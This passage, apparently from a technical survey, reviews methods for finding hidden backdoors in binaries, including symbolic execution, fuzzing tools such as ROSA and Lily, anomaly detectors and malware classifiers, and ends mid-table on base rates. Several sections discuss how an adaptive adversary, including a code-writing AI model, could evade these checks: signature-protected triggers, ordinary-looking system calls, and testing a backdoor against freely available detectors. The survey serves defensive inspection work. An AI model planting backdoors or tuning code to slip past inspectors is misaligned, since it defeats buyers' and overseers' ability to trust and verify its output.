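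In separate measurements, the specific protection made programs only about 10 to 30 percent slower, so a buyer might not notice it from performance alone.

A more recent result looks better for the inspector. *ReSMT* (2025) presents a solver-based tool that recovered the secret input from a small program and from all five obfuscated versions of it, including the most heavily obfuscated ones, which were very hard for a human engineer. But this was only one program, and *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) describes symbolic execution alone as often ineffective on obfuscated code.

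The difference probably depends largely on what the obfuscation was meant to stop. Path conditions remain solvable when the obfuscation targets human readers, but not when it targets symbolic execution itself. An adaptive adversary would target symbolic execution, so success rates on standard obfuscation are weak evidence of how well the method would work against one.

### Drawing out hidden behavior in malware

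Malware samples often do nothing suspicious in the laboratory because they are waiting for a command or checking whether they are being observed. Bailey and Nicholas describe several tools that use symbolic execution to uncover the hidden behavior. BINSEC's developers recorded ordinary runs of 11 malware samples, then used the solver to find inputs that would make the program take the other side of each branch. This revealed 43 behaviors that the first runs had not shown.

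Malverse, from Botacin and colleagues, works out which responses from the operating system would make the malware act, then patches the program to continue as if it had received them. Another method, from Bardin and colleagues, starts at a suspicious branch and works backward to prove that one side can never run. Obfuscators add these dead branches to clutter the code, so removing them leaves the analyst with fewer branches to examine.

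These methods could well help with a planted backdoor that starts a shell or contacts a server, because they expose that behavior to other tools that can recognize it. They would help less with the `sudo` backdoor, where the behavior they reveal is an ordinary successful login. Bailey and Nicholas also warn that large search spaces and dependence on the surrounding system still limit this work.

### Language models as helpers for the solver

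In 2026, several teams paired symbolic execution with language models. A solver is exact but gets stuck on some code, and a model may recognize what that code does. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026), for example, sends paths with numerical conditions to the solver and paths that depend on the meaning of the code to a model.

Bouras and Mechtaev (2026) describe Gordian in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*. Gordian uses a language model to write helper code for fragments that KLEE has difficulty analyzing. If the program takes the sine of an unknown number, for instance, the helper can search for a number with the required sine. KLEE then combines the helper's output with the other path conditions, and Gordian runs the original program on the resulting input to confirm that it works.

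On 53 programs from Xu and colleagues' benchmark, KLEE alone triggered 17 to 21 logic bombs, depending on its solver. Gordian triggered up to 50. ConcoLLMic, which relies on a language model for most of the reasoning, triggered 33 to 35 and processed about ten times as much text as Gordian.

In a sample of 100 attempts to write a helper that reverses a code fragment, only 45 led to an input that reached the intended path. Gordian checks every input on the original program, so a bad helper can cause it to miss a path but not to report a false one.

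In Symbolon, by Zhu and colleagues, an AI agent instead rewrites the program into a form that KLEE can handle more easily, even if this changes what the program does. The agent then tests the inputs KLEE generates on the original program. Symbolon also fully covered 50 of the 53 programs, with one minute of symbolic execution for each. It solved the hash case by trying every possible input, which worked only because the benchmark allows so few.

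Both systems need source code, and Symbolon's agent also uses names and comments as hints. An inspector might try both systems on decompiled code, which lacks most of those hints. The inspector could then check any trigger they found against the real binary, but the systems would miss a backdoor that the decompiler had left out.

*CogniCrypt* (Edward and Eslamimehr, 2026) applies symbolic execution to binaries. It uses a language model to select which path angr follows next, based on the disassembled code along each path, and a trained classifier to predict whether the path is malicious. They report 97.5 percent accuracy on a set that includes 2,500 malware samples written by language models. This is one of the few experiments on AI-written code.

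Edward and Eslamimehr's results are weak evidence for finding backdoors, because their samples are malware rather than otherwise useful programs with one hidden branch. The mathematical guarantees hold only if the classifier is right and the language model ranks the malicious path high enough for angr to reach it. They also assume that the adversary has no access to the detector's parameters or training data. A language model that chooses paths by how suspicious they look could miss an ordinary-looking branch, just as a human reader might.

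### Is an unresolved branch a warning?

Symbolic execution works best when the trigger compares a known input with a fixed value, perhaps after some simple arithmetic, and the inspector can say which operation needs protection. Hard-coded passwords and special network packets are triggers of this kind, and Firmalice found one of each. The method is much less reliable when a trigger needs a long series of requests, many loop iterations, or a particular state of the surrounding system. It can't recover a hard-to-guess secret behind a one-way function, though the tool can report the branch where it got stuck.

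A solver's failure on a branch might itself be a warning. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues argued in 2015 that obfuscated or evasive code in firmware would be "an excellent indicator of maliciousness", since firmware normally contains none. Their argument concerns code meant to defeat analysis, so it doesn't apply to every branch that a solver fails on.

Unresolved branches are very common in ordinary software. Bouras and Mechtaev ran KLEE for 36 hours on each of four common open-source programs: a calculator language and parsers for three data formats. Even with the solver that worked best on each program, KLEE reached only 14 to 45 percent of the lines. An inspector who rejected binaries for having an unresolved branch would reject nearly all of them.

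The warning becomes more useful if the inspector first narrows the search as Firmalice does. In its three test devices, the code leading to a protected operation contained between 212 and 1,144 basic blocks, few enough for a person or an AI agent to examine the doubtful branches one by one. Any of these branches that tests the input in a way the solver can't reverse, and then opens a protected operation, needs an explanation. In login software, the normal password check is one such branch. A second one that the program's description doesn't explain would be a good reason to reject the binary.

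No published experiment has measured how many clean programs such a rule would flag. The number might be higher for machine code written by a model, if the model's optimizations leave more conditions that solvers can't handle.

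## Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on one concrete input after another, so it doesn't have to solve formulas or model the operating system, but it proves nothing about inputs it hasn't tried. To find a backdoor, the fuzzer has to generate an input that triggers it, and the test oracle then has to flag that run. Fuzzers have become fairly good at generating such inputs, but before 2025 they had no oracle that could recognize a backdoor.

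### How a fuzzer explores a binary

Fuzzing began in 1990, when researchers fed random data to Unix utilities to see which ones crashed. Purely random data rarely gets far, because most programs reject it at the first check. AFL++, a widely used free fuzzer, therefore builds on the inputs that reach new code:

1. The tester supplies a few starting inputs, called seeds, such as a valid web request.
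2. AFL++ picks a seed and makes small random changes to it.
3. It runs the program on the changed input and records the coverage, meaning which parts of the code ran.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, AFL++ keeps it as a new seed. Otherwise it discards the input.

AFL++ measures coverage in edges, the possible jumps from one stretch of instructions to another. It keeps a map with one byte per edge, sets the map to zero before each run, and adds one to an edge's byte whenever the program takes that edge.

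If the source code is available, a compiler can insert the counting instructions. Kokkonis and colleagues explain that inserting them into a finished binary is hard to do reliably. AFL++ can instead run the binary in QEMU, an emulator (software that imitates a processor), which records the jumps between memory addresses. This is slower, but it doesn't require decompiling the binary.

The basic fuzzing loop should work well on machine code that a model writes directly, because a fuzzer only needs a program that runs. Unlike a decompiler, it doesn't rely on patterns that compilers produce.

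### Guessing a secret value

Suppose a payload runs only if four bytes of the input match a secret value. A byte has 256 possible values, so the number of guesses depends on whether the fuzzer can tell when part of the value is right:

- all four bytes at once: up to 256⁴ = 4,294,967,296 guesses
- one byte at a time: at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses

If the program compares all four bytes in one step, an input with three correct bytes takes the same edge as one with none. If it compares them one by one, the first correct byte leads to a new edge, so the fuzzer saves that input and has to guess only the remaining three. Finding the nine characters of `let_me_in` takes about 4.7 × 10²¹ guesses if the program compares them all at once, and 2,304 if it compares them one by one.

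Programs often compare several bytes at once, so a fuzzer may get no feedback when only some of them match. Some newer fuzzers create that feedback by splitting a long comparison into single-byte steps. Others observe which values the program compares its input with and copy those values into the input.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, on programs with 861 planted bugs, most of which needed a particular four-byte value to trigger them. In 24-hour runs, plain AFL found 15 of the bugs. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants in each binary, it found 655.

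These shortcuts work less well if the program first calculates something from the input. One planted bug was triggered only when three parts of the input satisfied a formula. AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after a median of 3.1 days. Angora, a fuzzer that tracks which input bytes affect each branch, typically needed about 100 seconds. None of these techniques help against a trigger protected by a cryptographic hash.

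A model might merge several comparisons into one calculation simply to make the code faster, which would also remove the partial feedback a fuzzer gets from separate comparisons. No published test has measured how often this happens.

### A crash is the wrong alarm

Testers often add sanitizers, checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory, but fuzzers still usually rely on crashes to detect bugs. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) points out that a program isn't necessarily free of bugs just because it doesn't crash.

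In the `sudo` example, a modern fuzzer may well generate `let_me_in`. The password leads to a new edge, so the fuzzer saves it as a seed, but a successful login isn't a crash, so the fuzzer carries on. The inspector now has the secret password in a folder of saved inputs, but nothing marks it as special.

Checking every saved seed by hand isn't practical for most programs. In tests by Kokkonis and colleagues, AFL++ saved an average of 167 seeds for `sudo` and 12,104 for the XML library libxml2. At two minutes per seed, checking them all would take about five and a half hours for `sudo` and 400 hours for libxml2.

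Ordinary fuzzing is more likely to find a bugdoor that corrupts memory, since it can crash the program. But the inspector may miss memory errors that don't cause a crash, because testers usually add the sanitizers that detect them when compiling from source.

### What planted bugs measure

To compare fuzzers, researchers need programs whose bugs they already know. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that plants such bugs automatically. The tool looks for input bytes that a program reads but barely uses, then adds code that corrupts memory if those bytes have a particular value. The best-known collection made with it, LAVA-M, has 2,265 bugs in four small Unix utilities.

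A LAVA bug has much the same trigger as a simple backdoor, but it crashes the program. LAVA therefore tests whether a fuzzer can find a secret value, but not whether it can recognize a backdoor's behavior after the value triggers it.

In an early test, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues gave a fuzzer five hours per bug and varied how many values would trigger each bug. The fuzzer found 79 percent of the bugs that any of about two million values could trigger, but none of the 12 that needed one exact value. Fuzzers have since become better at guessing constants, so that result is out of date for simple comparisons.

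Magma instead takes accidental bugs that developers had already fixed and puts them back into current versions of widely used programs. Markers in the code record whether a fuzzer *reaches* a bug, meaning that it runs the faulty code, and whether it *triggers* the bug, meaning that the input meets the condition for a fault. Magma then reruns the inputs that the fuzzer saved as crashes to check whether the fuzzer also *detects* the bug, meaning that it reports the fault. For a backdoor, reaching would mean running the comparison, triggering would mean supplying the secret value, and detecting would mean flagging the run.

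The current version of the Magma benchmark has 127 bugs in nine programs. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, ran three fuzzers on it for 24 hours. Together the fuzzers reached 77 bugs and triggered 43, of which AFL++ triggered 40. For the other 34, a fuzzer ran the faulty code but never met the condition that triggers the bug. The gap between reaching and triggering would probably be wider for backdoors, since whoever writes a backdoor chooses a condition that ordinary inputs don't meet.

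Magma also notes that nobody can observe some faults without a specification or a reference program to compare against. The `sudo` backdoor is one of these faults, because the program does exactly what it was coded to do.

Fuzzers that find planted bugs don't reliably find accidental ones. Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. In the 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs. The same programs contained at least 50 publicly known accidental bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

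The setup was part of the reason, because most of the accidental bugs needed a sanitizer to become visible, and 17 needed command-line options that the tests didn't use. Location also mattered. In three programs that the researchers examined closely, 85 percent of the planted bugs were at most one edge away from code that fuzzers covered easily. By contrast, to trigger two known bugs in the `file` utility, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside the easily covered code. However, in a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in `file`.

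A backdoor can resemble either group. Every password attempt reaches the comparison with `let_me_in`, so that comparison is as easy to reach as most LAVA bugs. An adaptive adversary would have good reason to put a backdoor somewhere harder to reach.

### ROSA: comparing similar runs

ROSA, a tool Kokkonis and colleagues presented in 2025, compares runs of a program instead of looking for crashes. It records system calls, which are the program's requests for the operating system to do things such as open a file, send data or start another program. The program should make the same types of system calls for two inputs of the same kind, such as two wrong passwords. A wrong password makes `sudo` print an error message, but `let_me_in` makes it start a new process and run a command.

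A tester can't list every kind of input a program accepts, so ROSA estimates which inputs belong together from the code they run. It works in two phases:

1. For one minute, AFL++ fuzzes the program. ROSA saves the inputs that take different combinations of edges as examples of normal behavior.
2. AFL++ then fuzzes the program again for hours. For each new input that it saves, ROSA finds the example with the most similar set of edges and compares the system calls. If the types of calls differ, ROSA reports the new input as suspicious.

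Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a program that has four edges:

| Input | Edges taken | Edges that differ from the new input | Types of system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | `read`, `open` |
| Example A | 1, 3 | 2 | `open` |
| Example B | 2 | 3 | not compared |

Example A is closer, so ROSA uses it for the comparison. The new input caused a `read` call and example A didn't, and one such difference is enough for ROSA to report a possible backdoor. If two examples are equally close, ROSA reports the input only if its calls differ from both examples' calls.

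If the first phase is too short, ROSA lacks examples of some legitimate behavior and raises false alarms. If it is too long, AFL++ may trigger the backdoor during this phase, and ROSA will save the result as normal. The researchers tried lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, and even at the worst setting, 72 percent of runs found the backdoor. With a one-minute first phase, AFL++ triggered the backdoor during that phase in 5.56 percent of runs, but this never prevented ROSA from finding it later.

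A person then has to check each report by running the program on both inputs and looking at the calls that differ. For a backdoored version of the file server ProFTPD, these calls showed the program switching to the administrator's identity and starting a command shell. The input appeared to be a request for help, and no file server needs to do those things to answer one. Each check takes about two minutes and doesn't involve reading machine code.

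### A benchmark of 17 backdoors

To test ROSA, Kokkonis and colleagues needed backdoors that still worked. They investigated 15 reports of real backdoors and kept seven. Four samples had disappeared, and two depended on old camera equipment that the team couldn't reproduce. They rejected the Trendnet case as harmless and left out the compression library xz because its trigger needs the attacker's private key.

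Four of the seven authentic backdoors came from the router manufacturers Belkin, D-Link, Linksys and Tenda. The other three came from attacks on PHP and the file servers ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The team added the `sudo` example and nine other synthetic backdoors, which a researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted in programs from Magma. ROSA's developers ran the tool without knowing how those nine worked.

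The team ran ROSA ten times on each backdoor, for eight hours at a time on eight processor cores. Because they tested Belkin with two sets of seeds, this made 180 runs, and 156 of them (87 percent) found the backdoor. It took about an hour and a half on average. These are some of the individual results, with those of Stringer, an older tool that looks for suspicious fixed text:

| Program | ROSA runs that found the backdoor | Average time | Average number of inputs to check | Found by Stringer |
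|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linksys router | 10 of 10 | 1.5 minutes | 1 | no |
| vsFTPd | 10 of 10 | 6 minutes | 4 | no |
| `sudo` | 10 of 10 | 8 minutes | 1 | no |
| SQLite database | 10 of 10 | 1 hour 3 minutes | 26 | no |
| PHP web server | 9 of 10 | 2 hours 4 minutes | 8 | yes |
| libpng image library | 8 of 10 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 2 | yes |
| libsndfile sound library | 7 of 10 | 5 hours 5 minutes | 12 | yes |
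| ProFTPD | 6 of 10 | 3 hours 38 minutes | 8 | yes |
| Belkin router, specialized seeds | 7 of 10 | 3 hours 49 minutes | 5 | no |
| Belkin router, standard seeds | 0 of 10 | none | 4 | no |

Across the benchmark, a person had to check about seven inputs per run, which is roughly 15 minutes' work and far less than reading thousands of seeds. But ROSA raises false alarms on most programs. With the standard seeds, AFL++ never triggered the Belkin backdoor, yet ROSA reported at least two inputs in every run, all harmless. A clean program would probably produce similar reports.

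That is acceptable for a careful audit of one router, but if each of the 100,000 binaries in the earlier example produced seven reports, checking them would take over 23,000 hours, or more than 11 years of one person's working time.

Stringer found only four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to check, but it was nearly 2,000 times faster than ROSA. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Stringer, because the team couldn't get two of the backdoors from its original evaluation to run. Still, a tool that depends on suspicious text would probably miss most of the triggers in this benchmark.

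The two tools partly complement each other. Stringer found four backdoors, three within seconds and the fourth in six minutes. ROSA missed each of these four in at least one of its ten runs. An inspector could reasonably run Stringer first, then use ROSA to look for backdoors that Stringer misses.

The team compiled all these programs from source code with ordinary tools, so the results support using ROSA on binaries but don't show how it would perform on machine code written by a model. In unusual code, the set of edges might be a poorer guide to which inputs belong together. ROSA would then raise more false alarms or match a backdoor input with the wrong example.

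### When the fuzzer never reaches the trigger

On this benchmark, all 24 unsuccessful runs failed because AFL++ never generated an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever AFL++ did generate one, ROSA's new comparison-based oracle recognized it.

The Belkin results show how much the search depends on the starting inputs, or seeds. None of the ten runs with standard web-server seeds succeeded. Kokkonis and colleagues then used requests that contained little besides a web address, because a secret value is easy to hide there, and seven of ten runs succeeded. An inspector who knows nothing about the trigger would have to prepare such seeds for each part of the input that outsiders control. This is feasible for a web server, but harder for a new program whose input format is known only from a short description.

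Leaving out xz was reasonable for a benchmark of fuzzers, since no fuzzer can forge a digital signature. But the 87 percent therefore applies only to backdoors with triggers that a fuzzer could plausibly find. A model that understands fuzzing could protect its trigger with a signature check, as the xz attackers did, and ROSA would report nothing unusual.

Without a mature harness, code that the fuzzer never reached is too common for an inspector to treat it as suspicious in itself. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) measured coverage for 337 code changes in 12 projects, and the fuzzer reached only about 32 percent of the code on average. Most of the gaps came from limitations in the harnesses, the small programs that pass inputs to the code under test. With recent harnesses, coverage of the changes was nearly complete. The paper also argues that a new unreachable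 area could attract attention in open-source projects, where developers regularly look at coverage reports.

### Payloads that make ordinary system calls

ROSA compares only the types of system calls, not their order, their number or the data they carry. If a payload makes the same types of calls as the most similar example, ROSA doesn't report it.

This weakness is limited because a call doesn't have to be rare to be suspicious. Several backdoors in the benchmark made only calls that harmless inputs also made, and ROSA still found them. For instance, `sudo` normally starts a process, but not after a wrong password.

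The `sudo` result depends on the examples from the first phase, though. If they had included a login with a valid password, ROSA might have matched `let_me_in` with that login, and both would have led to the same types of calls. The problem didn't arise in the test, where the only seed was the word "test". But an inspector who adds valid logins to improve coverage could make this backdoor harder to find.

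Other payloads differ from normal behavior only in degree. The Noiz2 game's 30-second and eight-hour network searches would presumably make the same types of calls, so ROSA would report no difference.

Kokkonis and colleagues accept that an advanced backdoor could escape their oracle, but argue that ROSA would still force attackers to build "more intricate (and thus more noticeable) backdoors". This is a good argument if people review the source code, since extra complexity gives them more to question. It is weaker for a binary that a model wrote directly, because a model can add complexity with little effort, and in heavily optimized machine code an inspector may not be able to tell that complexity from optimization. ROSA is also freely available, so a model with access to a computer could test its own backdoor against it. The 2025 evaluation didn't include an adversary who did that.

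### Comparing a new version with the old one

ROSA's developers have since tried to reduce its false alarms and running time. In their talk *Bringing automatic detection of backdoors to the CI pipeline*, Marcozzi and Kokkonis call both "a nightmare" for continuous integration, the automatic checks that software projects run on every proposed change. These checks usually allow fuzzers about ten minutes, and each false alarm can delay the developers.

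Their 2026 tool, Lily, fuzzes the new version of a program and also has access to the previous one. It reports an input only if two conditions hold:

- the input leads to a set of system calls that the new version doesn't produce on any input saved from earlier fuzzing
- the previous version doesn't produce the same set of calls on that input

In the vsFTPd attack, a username containing `:)` opened a command shell to the network. Lily reported this because the previous version of vsFTPd didn't open one. Lily also narrowed the 1,407 changed lines to the seven that a reviewer needed to read.

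Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on the 13 open-source programs from ROSA's benchmark. They used both commits, which are individual changes, and releases, which combine many changes:

| Ten-minute runs | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor found | 90% | 83% |
| False alarms on clean changes | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| False alarms if Lily checks only whether behavior is unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
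| False alarms if Lily checks only whether behavior is absent from the old version | 10% | 58% |

The last two rows show why Lily needs both conditions. Updates often add legitimate new behavior, and programs often behave unusually on rare inputs, but updates much less often add behavior that is unusual even for the new version.

The team also simulated an attacker who had added 100 inputs that trigger the backdoor to the saved collection, so that Lily would treat the resulting behavior as normal. Detection fell to 54 percent for commits and 46 percent for releases. A stricter mode, which removes saved inputs that behave differently in the two versions, restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to about 3 percent for commits and 18 percent for releases.

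Lily can't find a backdoor that was already in the old version, so its developers recommend auditing a program with ROSA before relying on Lily to check later changes. A buyer of a program written by a model could likewise audit the first version thoroughly and compare each later version with it. Lily currently uses source code to locate suspicious lines, but it doesn't need source code to compare system calls.

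This would work best if the model made small changes to an accepted version. Twelve of Lily's 17 false alarms on commits came from four very large, scattered updates to PHP. A model that regenerates the whole binary for every update would produce changes of that size each time.

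## Anomaly detection and malware classification

ROSA compares a program's runs with one another. Most anomaly detectors instead compare the program with what an analyst expects of that type of software, or with a large collection of files that people have labeled. Many of these detectors analyze the code without running it, so they don't have to find the trigger first. The drawback is false alarms, since a lot of harmless software is unusual in some way.

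### Functions a program shouldn't have

A web server answers requests from browsers, so it has little reason to open network connections of its own. *HumIDIFy* (Thomas, Garcia and Chothia) tests device firmware against expectations like this.

HumIDIFy unpacks a firmware image and processes each program in two steps. First, a classifier gives the program one of 24 labels, such as "web server", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The classifier uses only the text in the binary and the names of the functions it imports or exports, because these hardly depend on the type of processor. HumIDIFy then checks the program against a profile that an analyst wrote for that label. A simplified profile for web servers looks like this:

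```
uses_tcp && !uses_udp && may_read_write_files && !outgoing_socket
```

TCP and UDP are the two usual ways to send data over a network, and `!` means "not". If a program labeled as a web server uses UDP, it fails the profile, and HumIDIFy lists it for an analyst to examine.

The classifier correctly labeled 96.45 percent of 451 test binaries. Thomas and colleagues then ran the whole tool, HumIDIFy, on 50 firmware images containing 15,507 binaries. The classifier labeled 4,012 of these with a confidence of at least 0.9, so about three-quarters never reached the second step. Removing duplicates left 425 binaries. The classifier had labeled 392 of them correctly, and HumIDIFy flagged nine of those 392.

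One of the nine contained the Tenda backdoor, which listens for UDP messages. Two others had an undocumented configuration interface that gave privileged access to anyone who could already run commands on the device. The other six appeared harmless. For instance, one web server sent its log messages over UDP, and a remote-login program failed the check only because its library functions were built into the file.

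Nine programs are few enough for an analyst to check. But Thomas and colleagues don't report looking for backdoors in the programs that passed, so the tool's recall is unknown. They also exclude login bypasses, obfuscated backdoors and cryptographic ones, and they didn't test the tool against an adversary. HumIDIFy would almost certainly miss `let_me_in`, because a login program with a second password needs only the functions that an ordinary one has.

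A detector can also fail because its definition of "abnormal" is slightly too narrow. *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes a monitor that watches a running program for violations of a formal rule. The first version of the rule described a login bypass. It missed the xz backdoor, which technically lets the attacker run commands rather than bypass the login, so the rule had to be refined.

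### Suspicious constants and diverging runs

Thomas based a second tool, Stringer, on a different observation. Many known backdoors compare the input with fixed text, and a match leads to code that the program can't reach any other way. Stringer takes a binary and ranks its functions in four steps:

1. It finds the functions that compare text by looking at how the rest of the program calls them. Typically, one argument is fixed text, and the caller checks whether the result is zero. This works even if the binary contains no function names.
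2. It collects the fixed text that the program passes to these functions.
3. For each block of instructions, it lists the combinations of texts that the input has to match for the program to get there.
4. It scores each text by how much code it guards, then adds up the scores within each function.

Each block contributes this amount to the score of a text *s*:

- w × ln(1 + q / d)

In this formula, w is the number of instructions in the block, q is the share of the block's combinations that include *s*, and d is the number of jumps that lead to the block. A block of four instructions that the program can reach only by matching *s* adds 4 × ln 2, or 2.77. If *s* appears in one of four combinations and four jumps lead to the block, the block adds 0.24.

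The output lists functions from highest to lowest score. In the software of a Ray Sharp video recorder, for example, one function scored 37.66, with 34.89 from the text `664225` and 2.77 from `root`. The function accepts the username `root` with the fixed password `664225`, so its entry in the list contains both credentials an attacker needs.

Thomas ran Stringer on 7,590 firmware images containing about 2.5 million binaries, many of them duplicates. Besides the Ray Sharp backdoor, he found another in Q-See recorders and a fixed username and password in a TRENDnet web server. The Q-See program has 15,669 functions, and Stringer ranked the function containing the backdoor third after 45 seconds of analysis.

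However, there were too many reports for Thomas to read them all. He found the two recorder backdoors by searching the reports for usernames such as `admin` and `root`, so he might have missed a backdoor with less obvious text. He thought it wasn't feasible to calculate recall or a false positive rate, because too few suitable backdoors were publicly known.

Stringer later found only four of the 17 backdoors in ROSA's benchmark, and in FOSDEM's *Finding backdoors with fuzzing*, ROSA's developers complain of "tons of noise". Stringer missed the `sudo` example, possibly because of how it scores texts. It measures how much code a text guards, which is a poor indicator of how much power that code gives an attacker, and matching `let_me_in` leads to only an instruction or two of extra code.

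Weasel, by Schuster and Holz, looks for points where a server's execution paths diverge. It takes the server's binary and a model of the server's protocol, such as the steps of a file-transfer login. According to Thomas, Weasel sends the server different series of messages, records which functions run, and combines the records into a decision tree. For example, logins with valid and invalid passwords follow the same path until the server has checked the password.

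Weasel uses rules of thumb to find the branches that handle authentication. It then examines the suspicious paths around them with other static and dynamic methods, and reports places in the code that may contain a hidden login or command.

This approach is useful because ordinary logins can lead the tool to the right part of the program even if it never tries the secret password. Weasel found several backdoors, some that researchers had planted and some already known in real devices. But it works only for servers whose protocol the analyst can model beforehand. A new program with its own protocol would need a new model, and if an AI wrote the program, the analyst would presumably have to build that model from the program's description.

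### How analysts sort malware

Malware detectors draw on far more data than backdoor detectors, but they are designed to find a different kind of code. Malware is typically a separate program that is always active, as Thomas points out, whereas a backdoor is part of an otherwise legitimate program and stays inactive until it is triggered.

Searching for signatures takes the least computation of any method. A signature is a pattern taken from known malware, such as a sequence of instructions or system calls. A scanner can check huge numbers of files for it, but recompiling or obfuscating the malware can break the match.

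Analysts also run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. They can then write rules that describe the behavior instead of the bytes, though such rules need testing. In *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, Botelho (2026) had Claude write eight detection rules from a static analysis of one piece of malware. When the malware ran in a sandbox, four of the rules did not fire. Claude revised them, and all eight then worked.

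Triage means deciding which files need a closer look. The hardest go to human reverse engineers, who work through the disassembled or decompiled code until they understand what it does. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports that experts suffer from fatigue and find it hard to judge files consistently. There is also no automatic way to confirm a verdict.

AI has reduced the work this last stage takes. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor from the hacking group Turla, working from the binaries and vendors' documentation.

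A backdoor that a model has just written would probably get past the early stages of malware screening. Signatures come from earlier malware, so the scanner may have nothing to match. In the sandbox, the program would behave normally unless somebody supplied the trigger. If triage sends only suspicious-looking files to experts, they would never read this one. An inspector would therefore have to send apparently clean programs for close analysis too.

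### Classifiers trained on labeled files

A statistical classifier learns from files that people have marked as malicious or harmless. Software first converts each file into numerical features, such as its size, the functions it imports and how often certain patterns occur in its text. Training finds combinations of features that separate the two groups. The classifier then scores each new file and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but produces more false alarms.

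Even crude features can work well on familiar malware. Thomas's review describes a classifier that sorted malware into families with 87 percent accuracy using only the lengths of functions. Adding the text in the files raised accuracy to 98.8 percent. Another team converted binaries into grayscale images, compared the images, and reached about 97 percent accuracy. These figures show that related malware looks alike, but matching it to known families is much easier than recognizing something new.

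A larger and more recent test uses *EMBER2024* (2025), a dataset with features and labels for more than 3.2 million files in six formats. It includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that at first evaded every antivirus product on the file-scanning service VirusTotal.

The classifier published with the dataset detects 94.48 percent of the malware in the ordinary test set at a false positive rate of 1 percent. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the classifier performs substantially worse on the challenge set. The 94.48 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the classifier detects malware that has already escaped other detectors.

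The age of the training data is a related problem. The EMBER2024 files date from September 2023 to December 2024, so a classifier trained only on them has no training examples from the past two years. Its recall will probably fall as malware changes, though how far depends on what attackers do. The EMBER2024 paper, which studies evasive malware and newly emerging families, calls for more work on robust classifiers.

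Language models can also classify decompiled code. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) tested four general models on Ghidra's output and other static analysis results for files from a 2017 dataset. The best had a precision of 82.5 percent and a recall of 74.4 percent. The others caught a large share of the malware but were much less precise. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger agents of late 2026 would probably do better.

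Deliberately altered samples are harder still:

- In one experiment, AI agents altered malicious Android apps without breaking them, and 97 percent of the attacks on detectors succeeded after an average of three queries, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026).
- Zhang, Tao and colleagues, in *PELICAN*, altered programs to mislead 15 models that analyze binaries, and succeeded in 86.09 percent of attempts. Their targets included models for tasks such as disassembly and recovering function signatures, so this figure isn't specific to malware detection.

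The first result matters most for an adaptive adversary, because if three queries are enough on average to change the detector's answer, a code model that can run the detector hardly needs to understand how it works. But both experiments altered existing programs to do this, and neither tested whether a classifier could find one hidden branch in otherwise useful software.

### Project Ire

Microsoft announced Project Ire, an AI agent that classifies malware without human help, in August 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. It is meant to do the job of a human reverse engineer, starting from a file of unknown origin:

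1. Automated tools identify the file's type and structure and mark areas that deserve attention.
2. The frameworks angr and Ghidra reconstruct the control-flow graph.
3. A language model works through important functions one at a time, calls further tools when it needs them, and adds each finding to a "chain of evidence".
4. A separate tool checks the claims in the report against that evidence and against statements from human experts.
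5. The system writes a final report and labels the file malicious or benign.

The fourth step helped in one of Microsoft's examples. Ire correctly found that a program shut down antivirus software, but it also misidentified one function as a defense against debugging. The checking tool marked that claim as unsupported. Microsoft's Mike Walker said in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that Ire's verdict has sometimes differed from a human expert's and turned out to be right.

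Microsoft published results from two tests:

| Test | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 "hard-target" files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware. The hard-target files had defeated Microsoft's other automated systems and were waiting for human experts. They were also newer than the training data of Ire's language models. Recall may therefore have fallen from 0.83 to 0.26 because the files were both difficult and new, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

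The second test is closer to an inspector's situation, because a carefully hidden backdoor would also get past the routine checks. Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware in that test, so a verdict of "benign" on such a file is only weak evidence that it is safe. Ire was still useful, because an expert would otherwise have had to analyze every file it correctly identified.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have published newer accuracy figures. In August 2026, its *Project Ire* page still gave only the driver results and described the release inside Microsoft Defender as yet to come.

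Ire's high precision also depends on how much malware the tests contained. The published rates imply that about 54 percent of the drivers and 55 percent of the hard-target files were malicious. Few buyers would expect such a large share of ordinary programs to contain a backdoor.

### When backdoors are rare

Let π be the share of programs that are backdoored, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Then:

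- precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose an inspector checks a million programs and 100 of them contain a backdoor. The table applies published rates to this case, starting with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro on BinaryAudit. The last row is hypothetical:

| Source of the rates | Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BinaryAudit | 49% | 17% | 49 | about 170,000 | 0.03% |
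| EMBER2024 classifier, ordinary test set | 94.48% | 1% | 94 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
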